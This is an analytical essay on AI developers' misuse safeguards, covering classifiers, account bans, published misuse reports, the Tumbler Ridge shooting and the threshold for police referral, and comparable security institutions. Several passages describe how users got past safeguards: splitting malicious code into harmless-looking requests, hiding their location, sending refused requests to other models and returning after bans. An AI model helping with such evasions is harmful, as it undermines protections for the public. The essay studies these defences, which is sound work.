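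There is a case for defending against the method used in the last plot, because attackers copy each other, as the failed London bombers of July 2005 did. If the TSA had ignored a method that nearly worked, somebody else might have tried it more skilfully. But such defences protect only against imitators, and sometimes a defence against one attack creates an opportunity for another. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit, using the kind of door that airlines had installed to keep hijackers out, and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

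## What AI developers' misuse reports show

Anyone who misuses an AI model on its developer's servers has to send every request through the developer's systems, where the developer can read it. The developer loses this access if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Since 2024, several developers have reported on the misuse they have caught. Most of it is ordinary fraud, propaganda and hacking, but a few cases concern weapons or dangerous biology.

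### Blocking requests and banning accounts

A real-time classifier is an automated filter that blocks a dangerous request or answer before the user receives help. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the arrangement they expect leading developers to use. One classifier checks each request and rejects harmful ones. Requests that pass go to the model, which is itself trained to refuse dangerous questions. A second classifier then checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

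Account enforcement means detecting, investigating and banning users who break the developer's rules. It usually comes after the model has given the user some help, because investigators need to see a pattern of behaviour. Google uses both defences for its Gemini models.

Investigators can catch schemes that a classifier would let through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Anthropic's model, Claude, played most of the available matches. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but in two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude almost never refused. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only from the operation as a whole.

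Banning an account does not undo the help its user has already received. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

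This delay matters more when the user needs less help. A romance scammer needs new messages every day for months, so a ban in the third week cuts off most of them, but somebody who needs one answer may have it before anyone looks at the account. The Tumbler Ridge shooting made a separate question urgent, which is whether a developer should also tell the police about a user it has banned.

Classifiers and account bans work better together. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting an answer. If the developer bans the account after five blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if the user can open 40 accounts, the chance returns to 87 per cent. The protection therefore depends heavily on how easily a banned user can return.

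### Fraud, propaganda and malware

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most of the users the report describes wanted to do familiar things faster. Russian-speaking criminals worked on programs that steal passwords, and Chinese-language accounts drafted phishing emails for a campaign against targets such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so these users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere.

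OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave these hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. This finding covers only the models' answers, because OpenAI cannot verify what people do with them outside its service. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This estimate compares numbers of uses and does not measure how much money either kind saved or cost.

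OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers two scams, four covert influence operations and one operation that collected information about Americans. In one scam, a Cambodian network posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. In the other, scammers invented law firms that offered to recover fraud victims' money and charged them fees. The accounts that collected information about Americans, which were probably in China, asked about US officials and the locations of federal buildings, and drafted emails apparently meant to win the recipients' trust.

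The dating scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not check these claims, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

In one of the influence cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

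Later reports in 2026 follow the same pattern, with widely varying results for the attackers:

- In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese networks that posted about data centres and tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no response.
- In August, OpenAI banned accounts tied to romance and investment fraud in the Cambodian town of Poipet, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports. It also banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake index of national "sovereignty", according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.
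- On 8 October, OpenAI reported a Russian operation that ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* says that OpenAI rated its impact at five, the second-highest level on the scale it uses and the highest it has given. It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill notes in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI would have had much less to find, and the campaign could have continued much as before.

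Google's investigators see misuse beyond the company's own users because they also help victims of cyberattacks and study the attackers' tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a software flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Google warned the makers, which may have prevented the attack. The criminals' code contained an invented severity score and other signs that an AI model had helped to write it, but Google does not believe the model was Gemini. If that is right, Gemini's classifiers and account bans could not have stopped them.

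The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Each account received a risk score that added up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

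Guru and colleagues infer that more attackers are using AI and that their actions carry higher risk, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The way they selected accounts may explain more of it. They picked these accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to classify what the users did. If they had included 100 risky accounts in each half-year, with 200 low-risk accounts in the first half and only 79 in the second, the risky share would have risen from 33 to 56 per cent without any change in the number of risky accounts. The trend may well be real, but a rising share of a selected sample cannot show that the total number of risky users is growing.

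### Five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. It believes no private company had published such evidence before. All five involve dual-use research, which could lead to a treatment or a weapon.

| Work the user wanted help with | Model | What the classifier did | How Anthropic found the account |
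|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to study changes that help chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Not named | Blocked the requests | The block prompted an investigation |
| Planning and analysing experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Did not stop the work on these weaker models | Not stated |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Claude Opus 5 | Let it through | Partly stated: logins led to a group of accounts it had already banned |
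| Catalogue of venom toxins, and software to design new versions | Not named | Let most of it through, by design | Not stated; banned for evading regional limits |
| Redesign of toxins by computer for a national research programme | Not named | Let most of it through, by design | Not stated; banned under the same regional rule |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as intended and blocked every exchange about the grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, on a virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. Such work can help vaccine developers, but the applicants, apparently civilians, planned to do it at a military institute. That was one reason Anthropic investigated even though the exchanges had been blocked.

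Investigators found that the request had come from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its service. The platform hid its users' location and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other developers and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through new accounts under new identities. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Even a perfect block on the first application would not have prevented any of this.

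The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The virus kills about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans, and the planned experiments included mutations linked to airborne spread in animals. Anthropic judges that Claude's contribution here was mainly clerical. It puts less strict filters on models it considers too weak to give much expert help, and argues that the strict filters on its stronger models force such researchers onto weaker ones. That is plausible, but this case alone does not demonstrate it, because Anthropic describes no attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model.

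Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A ban had almost no chance of taking effect before Claude had given the help. The classifier allowed the project because it aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted to keep the gene's effect or transfer it to another virus.

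Anthropic's classifier did not block the two toxin projects because they fell outside what it was built to stop. It is meant to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were designing new compounds, mostly for medical purposes. One of them wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe the toxins vaguely. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from a region it does not serve. A researcher doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

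Anthropic does not claim that any of these working scientists meant to cause harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries to protect them. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases therefore show how the defences handled difficult requests, but they don't show that the defences prevented five attacks.

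### Trusted access and data retention

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow beneficial biology while blocking harmful biology, because the requests can be identical. It wants to keep filtering the most dangerous content and to offer advanced biological help only through trusted access, to users whose identity and purpose have passed a check. A version already exists for computer security. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited activity, but people who do defensive work can apply to a verification programme to continue tasks that attackers also perform.

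Anthropic also argues that developers need to retain some user data. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Without records, investigators cannot connect a suspicious request with the same user's earlier requests. Retention has a drawback for honest customers, such as a company that does not want its unpublished research on somebody else's servers.

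Trusted access is more like a gun permit than an ordinary background check, because applicants are refused unless they make a case for access. It also means the developer doesn't have to guess a stranger's intentions from one technical question. In all five biological cases, the users hid their locations, so a serious identity check would probably have kept them out, or at least made them find someone eligible to apply for them.

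A scientist at a recognised institute in a permitted country would be a harder test. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such people could answer questions about their purpose honestly and still pass the check. The check also applies only to the developers that use it. Anthropic says other companies have taken similar steps, but the chikungunya platform had already found a more permissive model for the requests that Claude refused.

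Mistakes would fall on legitimate researchers, especially those without a well-known employer. A wrongly refused biologist loses time and perhaps a useful result.

### What it would take to measure prevention

The companies wrote all these reports about their own defences and chose what to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they are useful to other investigators but unsuitable for calculating how often misuse is stopped. The reports also contain admissions that a company would have preferred not to make, such as that a banned operator quickly returned. These deserve more trust than general claims of success.

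Working out what share of misuse developers stop requires the total number of attempts, including those that nobody noticed. OpenAI's figure of more than 40 networks would be most of them if there had been 45, but only about 1% if there had been 4,000. The closest figure to a rate in Anthropic's report covers one Iranian hacker. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he disguised his purpose, as a serious attacker would.

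Reading a random sample of accounts would not fill the gap, because plotters are rare. Suppose reviewers read the full records of 10,000 accounts and found no one planning an attack. They could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 accounts belonged to plotters. On a service with 100 million users, there could still be up to about 30,000 plotters.

Planted tests, like those at airport checkpoints, would be more informative than misuse reports. A developer could pay outsiders to pose as plotters, then report how many the classifier blocked and how many accounts its investigators found. These tests would have the same limits as any mock attack, but because the number of attempts would be known, the developer could calculate the share that were stopped.

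For more common kinds of misuse, a developer could also estimate how many offenders it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the classifier finds 40 offenders, investigators who never see its alerts find 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The investigators found 12 of the classifier's 40, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all offenders, there were about 100, and the two methods together caught 58 and missed about 42. Careful users may evade both methods, so the true number missed could be higher.

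A useful report would also include how long each user had been breaking the rules before the ban, what help they received in that time and how soon they came back. It would count the harmless users the developer blocked or banned by mistake. An outside body would have to check the records, since a company could otherwise improve its published rate by changing what it counts as an attempt.

Even these figures would measure only how often a developer withheld its own help. To show that a ban prevented an attack, someone has to find out what the user did next, and other developers or the police are more likely to know that than the developer that issued the ban. OpenAI learned what happened to the campaign against Japan's prime minister only because the user returned and told ChatGPT about it.

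### How safeguards add time

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn tests of this kind into an estimate of risk. They give an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Novices have limited patience, so a safeguard can reduce harm by slowing an attack, even if a persistent user could eventually get round it.

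The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that somebody who spends time t on an attempt will succeed, and f(t) is the distribution of time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. A developer calculates R without the AI system and again with the safeguarded system, and the difference is the extra harm, or uplift, the system causes.

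Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day and needs r requests to reach a given chance of success, which takes r/Q days. If getting round the safeguards for all r requests takes a further E(r) days, reaching the same chance takes r/Q + E(r) days. Attackers who give up after r/Q days but before r/Q + E(r) days have a lower chance of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 novices start each year and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. Suppose also that the work needs 60 requests at two a day, and that getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra 18 hours.

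| | Days needed | Novices who keep going that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 300 | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI system without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| AI system with safeguards | 75 | 15 | 1.5 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 3.9 successes a year to 1.4. They do this without making any request impossible.

Clymer and colleagues would measure the extra time by paying a red team to attack the system and get answers to a set of harmful requests. A separate team would test how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks after a ban. If a new account takes three days and an attacker loses five accounts, bans add 15 days. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, but it was an experienced business rather than a novice.

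The developer would continue testing after release and correct any serious weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulate the discovery of a method that defeats every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the risk crosses the acceptable limit after three months, so correcting the weakness within a month is fast enough. But they assume that the discovery does not increase the number of attempts, and a widely shared method could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

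By the paper's own account, the argument is also "difficult to justify" where a small number of requests can lead to significant harm. If the novices in the example needed four requests instead of 60, the work would take two days and the safeguards would add three. Hardly anybody would give up within five days, and a correction made a month later would come too late. The paper leaves such fast attacks as an open question. It describes a similar difficulty where there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can represent them all.

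The calculation also depends on attackers giving up. Aum Shinrikyo's members worked on biological and chemical weapons for years despite repeated failures, so a delay of 45 days would have meant little to them. The example leaves out experts because it starts from the claim that the AI system can add to the risk only by helping novices. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases were not novices, so a safety case of this kind would not have covered any of them.

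## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the rule for telling the police

Developers seldom learn what a banned user does next, but in one case OpenAI did. In June 2025 it closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

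### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

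CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes the threshold for telling the police as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities".

Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

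### What reporters and plaintiffs add

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do, with some urging the company's leaders to alert the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* also includes a statement in which OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, but did not confirm what its staff advised.

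In September 2026 Mark Follman of Mother Jones published the first report on the chats, after reading "significant portions" of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The chats included long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of firearms and explosives. ChatGPT sometimes refused to take part, but not always. On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar asked it about the timing of school shootings. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, Follman also reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

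Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in California in the spring. Another 30 suits followed in September, from staff and pupils, and the province and the school district sued later that month. There were 41 suits by 20 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They allege much more about the decision than OpenAI has confirmed:

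- The province says that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders applied a "higher threshold", as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports.
- Other plaintiffs say that the company's global affairs team, which handles its politics and public policy, blocked the referral. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.
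- The families' lawyers say that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands".

The province accuses OpenAI of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". It also wants the company to help pay for a new school. In its November filing, OpenAI said that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. It added that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen, starting in November 2025, from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. No court has yet decided which account of the decision is right.

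### A ban on someone planning violence

A ban interrupts a spammer's income, whereas Van Rootselaar did not need ChatGPT to shoot anybody. The ban could take away a chatbot, but it did not change her intentions or her access to weapons. It also left OpenAI unable to monitor her, because the company did not know that the other account was hers. OpenAI could have kept monitoring her if it had left the original account open, but ChatGPT would then have continued to serve a user whom the company suspected of furthering violence.

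Unlike a company, the police can visit a user, talk to relatives and a school, look for guns and ask a court to have them removed. A referral is useful mainly because it gives what the company has read to people who can investigate further.

### "Credible" and "imminent"

Of OpenAI's two conditions, a credible threat is one that the person seems to mean and be able to carry out, and an imminent threat is one that is about to happen. Imminence makes sense as a test for an emergency call, when officers must leave at once and cannot check anything first, but it works badly for slow plans. The attack was eight months away when OpenAI reviewed the account, so even a reviewer who knew its exact date would have had to say that it was not imminent.

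The reason for a strict rule is that people write about violence for many harmless purposes, and attackers are so rare that nearly everyone caught by a looser rule would be harmless. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and raises privacy concerns. Lowering the threshold would catch some future attackers sooner, but it would also send officers to many more people who would never have hurt anyone.

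Reviewers also saw only the chats. Van Rootselaar had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. The police had dealt with her before, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the cases moved there partly because the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who would be witnesses are in Canada.

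These earlier contacts can support either side of the argument over telling the police. Officers who already had a file on her might have learned more from a report about gun violence than a reviewer in California could. But local institutions, unlike OpenAI, knew her in person, and they did not prevent the attack either.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before she wrote. Reviewers can now refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if the changes came before the shooting, OpenAI might have identified the account by rechecking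 its old bans.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon said after talking to Altman that the company would recheck old cases under the new criteria. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. By September the minister's office said that OpenAI had undertaken such a review of old cases and was in touch with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. It called these steps important but said it was too early to call them sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still examining the company's practices.

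OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the procedure. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They refer the more serious cases for a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording of this test has barely changed since 2025, but OpenAI now accepts different evidence that a case meets it. An outsider cannot tell how much this changes the threshold for reporting without knowing how many people OpenAI reports.

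OpenAI promised transparency about this, but its *Trust & transparency* figures for the first half of 2026 do not include referrals over violence. They include 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case.

Child abuse images are much easier to report at scale than violent fantasies, because the image is itself evidence of a crime and US law requires companies to report it. Someone who fantasises about a shooting may have committed no offence, so the reviewer has to predict what that person will do.

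Developers do not appear to share a standard for making this prediction. O'Leary offered to help bring the industry together to write one. Anthropic warned governments about the platform behind the chikungunya research, but the platform was an organised business, so the warning is little evidence of how the company would treat one frightening customer.

### Legal duties in Canada and the United States

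Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler expects the act to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion chatbots. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful output and have protocols for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence. In some crises the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. Neither that requirement nor publishing a safety plan amounts to a duty to call the police. The bill had not passed its second reading by late September.

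British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants the Criminal Code changed so that prosecutors can hold AI companies to account. The federal justice minister's office replies that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the code needs no change. He thinks the bill would make cases against AI companies easier to argue because it would set out the companies' responsibilities.

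In the United States, the plaintiffs are trying to extend an older duty that California places on psychotherapists, who are expected to take steps to protect an identifiable person when they hear a serious threat against that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack, relies on a duty of this kind. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even if the judge rejects that answer, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that anyone could have identified the victims from the chats. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting of April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn.

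Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley set a hearing for 17 December on whether the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia, so a ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the police could be a long way off. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Whether a lower threshold would have helped

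A looser rule would very probably have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar to the RCMP in the summer of 2025, since OpenAI says it would do so under its present criteria. To prevent the attack, the police would still have had to take the report seriously, find lawful grounds to act, and do something that made a difference eight months later. Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari the day before his attack but let him keep his gun.

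If each of these three steps had an even chance of success, the referral would have had a one-in-eight chance of stopping the attack. The province fairly claims in its complaint that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but the chance that it would have done so was probably well below even. Bruno (2026), who wants stricter regulation of AI companies, also warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that one report would certainly have worked.

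A call to the police with a one-in-eight chance of saving eight people saves one life on average, but OpenAI would have to refer everyone who met the same standard. Suppose a looser rule refers 2,000 people for each future attacker, and the police spend ten hours on each at $100 an hour. That would cost $2 million per life saved, well within the range American regulators usually accept. With 10,000 referrals per attacker, it would cost $10 million, at the top of that range. So police time alone is not a decisive objection to a looser rule, unless the real ratio is much higher than this. OpenAI and the police could estimate the ratio by tracking what officers found after each referral.

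The police could also reduce the hours needed by checking their own records first. If a half-hour check of each name left one in ten needing the full ten hours, the 2,000 referrals would take 3,000 hours instead of 20,000. Van Rootselaar might well have been among the names kept, since the police had dealt with her before. They would be more likely to miss an attacker they didn't already know.

The harm to privacy is harder to estimate. Nearly all of the 2,000 would have written something disturbing in what they took to be a private conversation, and some would be ill or suicidal, so a police visit could make things worse for them. If users came to expect such reports, people who want help might stop describing their thoughts, and people who want to attack could move to a downloaded model that no company monitors. Milder responses would avoid some of these harms. OpenAI already notifies parents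 in rare cases when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name someone to contact.

I would expect the case for a lower threshold to be stronger still when the possible harm is larger.

On the same arithmetic, an attack that could kill 8,000 people would justify a thousand times as many referrals per attacker, though the intrusion on harmless users would grow in proportion. A referral rule should therefore weigh how many people a plan could kill as well as how soon it might happen. The rule would still depend on the plotter saying something alarming. Van Rootselaar wrote at length about killing, but someone who asked only technical questions would give reviewers much less to judge.

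## Why everyday crime and mass-casualty threats have separate institutions

A police referral in the Tumbler Ridge case would have passed a user's case from a company that deals with everyday abuse to officers who can act against a would-be killer. Many fields divide work this way, with one group handling frequent small harms and another handling rare large ones. The table compares four such pairs.

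| Institution | Aim | Failure it tolerates | Main test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local police | Catch offenders and keep crime down | Many unsolved crimes | Crime and arrest figures | Mostly local taxpayers |
| Counter-terrorism units | Stop attacks before they happen | Officially none | Exercises, and inquiries after an attack | Mostly national taxpayers |
| Shop security | Keep theft cheap | A small share of the stock | Stocktaking | The shop and its customers |
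| Nuclear plant security | Defeat an attack of a specified strength | None up to that strength | Mock attacks | The operator |
| General laboratory safety | Protect staff from accidents | Minor spills and injuries | Inspections and accident records | The laboratory |
| Controls on dangerous pathogens | Keep pathogens from escaping and from people who would misuse them | No loss, however small, may go unreported | Inspections, stock records and checks on staff | The laboratory, with taxpayers funding the inspectors |
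| AI account enforcement | Find and ban abusive users | Some help before the ban | The company's own review of cases | The company |
| AI capability thresholds | Keep a model from contributing to severe harm | Very little | Tests of the model and its safeguards | The company |

### Terrorism cases in a crime-fighting agency

Before 2001 the FBI handled both everyday crime and mass-casualty threats. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes how ordinary policing methods shaped the response to the truck bomb that exploded under the World Trade Center in February 1993 and killed six people. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. Agents traced the van within days and arrested the man who had rented it when he went back for his $400 deposit.

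The prosecution of the 1993 World Trade Center bombers was excellent work by the standards of ordinary crime. But a trial decides only whether the defendants are guilty, and a conviction closes the case. Nobody had the job of asking whether the bombing was the first of several. The convictions also persuaded politicians and journalists that the legal system could cope with terrorism. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, an associate of the bomber Ramzi Yousef, stayed free and later helped plan the attacks of September 2001.

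The FBI judged its staff mainly on arrests, prosecutions and convictions. A long intelligence investigation might produce none of these, so it did little for an agent's career. New agents trained for 16 weeks and spent a total of three days on terrorism and espionage. In 1998 the FBI made national security, including counter-terrorism, its top priority, but two years later it had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. Its director had told Congress after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing that solving such crimes was not enough. However, he left the field offices free to set their own priorities, and most chose local crime.

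An agency that is rewarded for handling frequent cases can neglect rare attacks, even when its detectives have the skills to investigate them. This is a reason to give rare attacks a separate unit with its own budget.

### Shop theft and the design basis threat

A shop has no reason to stop every theft. If a second guard costs $40,000 a year and would prevent $25,000 of losses, a sensible manager accepts the losses.

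By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires operators of American nuclear plants to defend "with high assurance" against the attackers described in a "design basis threat". The NRC's regulations have included such a description since 1979. The 2007 final rule, *Design Basis Threat*, covers both sabotage that would release radiation and theft of material usable in a weapon.

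The attackers' exact numbers and weapons are secret, but their general description is public. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes them as a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) says that under the 2007 revision they may come in several teams from several directions. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the rule added attackers "willing to kill or be killed", attacks by water and attacks over the internet.

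At least once every three years, a mock force attacks each nuclear plant and tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. These exercises let guards practise against an attack they have never faced, and can expose weaknesses that would otherwise go unnoticed because no one has attacked the plant. In such exercises during the 1990s, NRC inspectors found serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested, none of which terrorists had attacked.

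The NRC tests only against the threat it has written down. Its 2007 rule leaves out attacks from the air, which it treats as a matter for the federal government. Cost can also influence which threats the NRC includes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if the NRC had considered what operators could afford to defend against, rather than what terrorists might do.

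### Dangerous pathogens

Biology laboratories have rules about gloves, spills and waste. These rules are designed for staff who want to avoid accidents, and the usual result of a failure is a cut finger or an infection that one person recovers from. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program has separate rules for several dozen of the most dangerous microbes and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Those rules are designed for the possibility that somebody might want to misuse them.

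Congress began to build the current controls on dangerous pathogens after Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist, and the supplier grew suspicious when he kept phoning to ask why the order was late. Possessing plague bacteria was not a crime on its own, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Today a laboratory must register before it can hold a listed pathogen. It must also keep an inventory and immediately report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the grounds for refusal resemble those that bar people from buying a gun.

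Background checks on laboratory staff, like those used against everyday crime, can miss a dangerous person who has no criminal record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had worked with anthrax for years and had no criminal record. The rules now require laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens to keep assessing the behaviour of staff after hiring them, which resembles threat assessment more than a records search.

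### Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI companies have made the same division internally. They enforce their rules on accounts in response to what users do. Under a separate frontier safety framework, a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests new models against them and promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches one.

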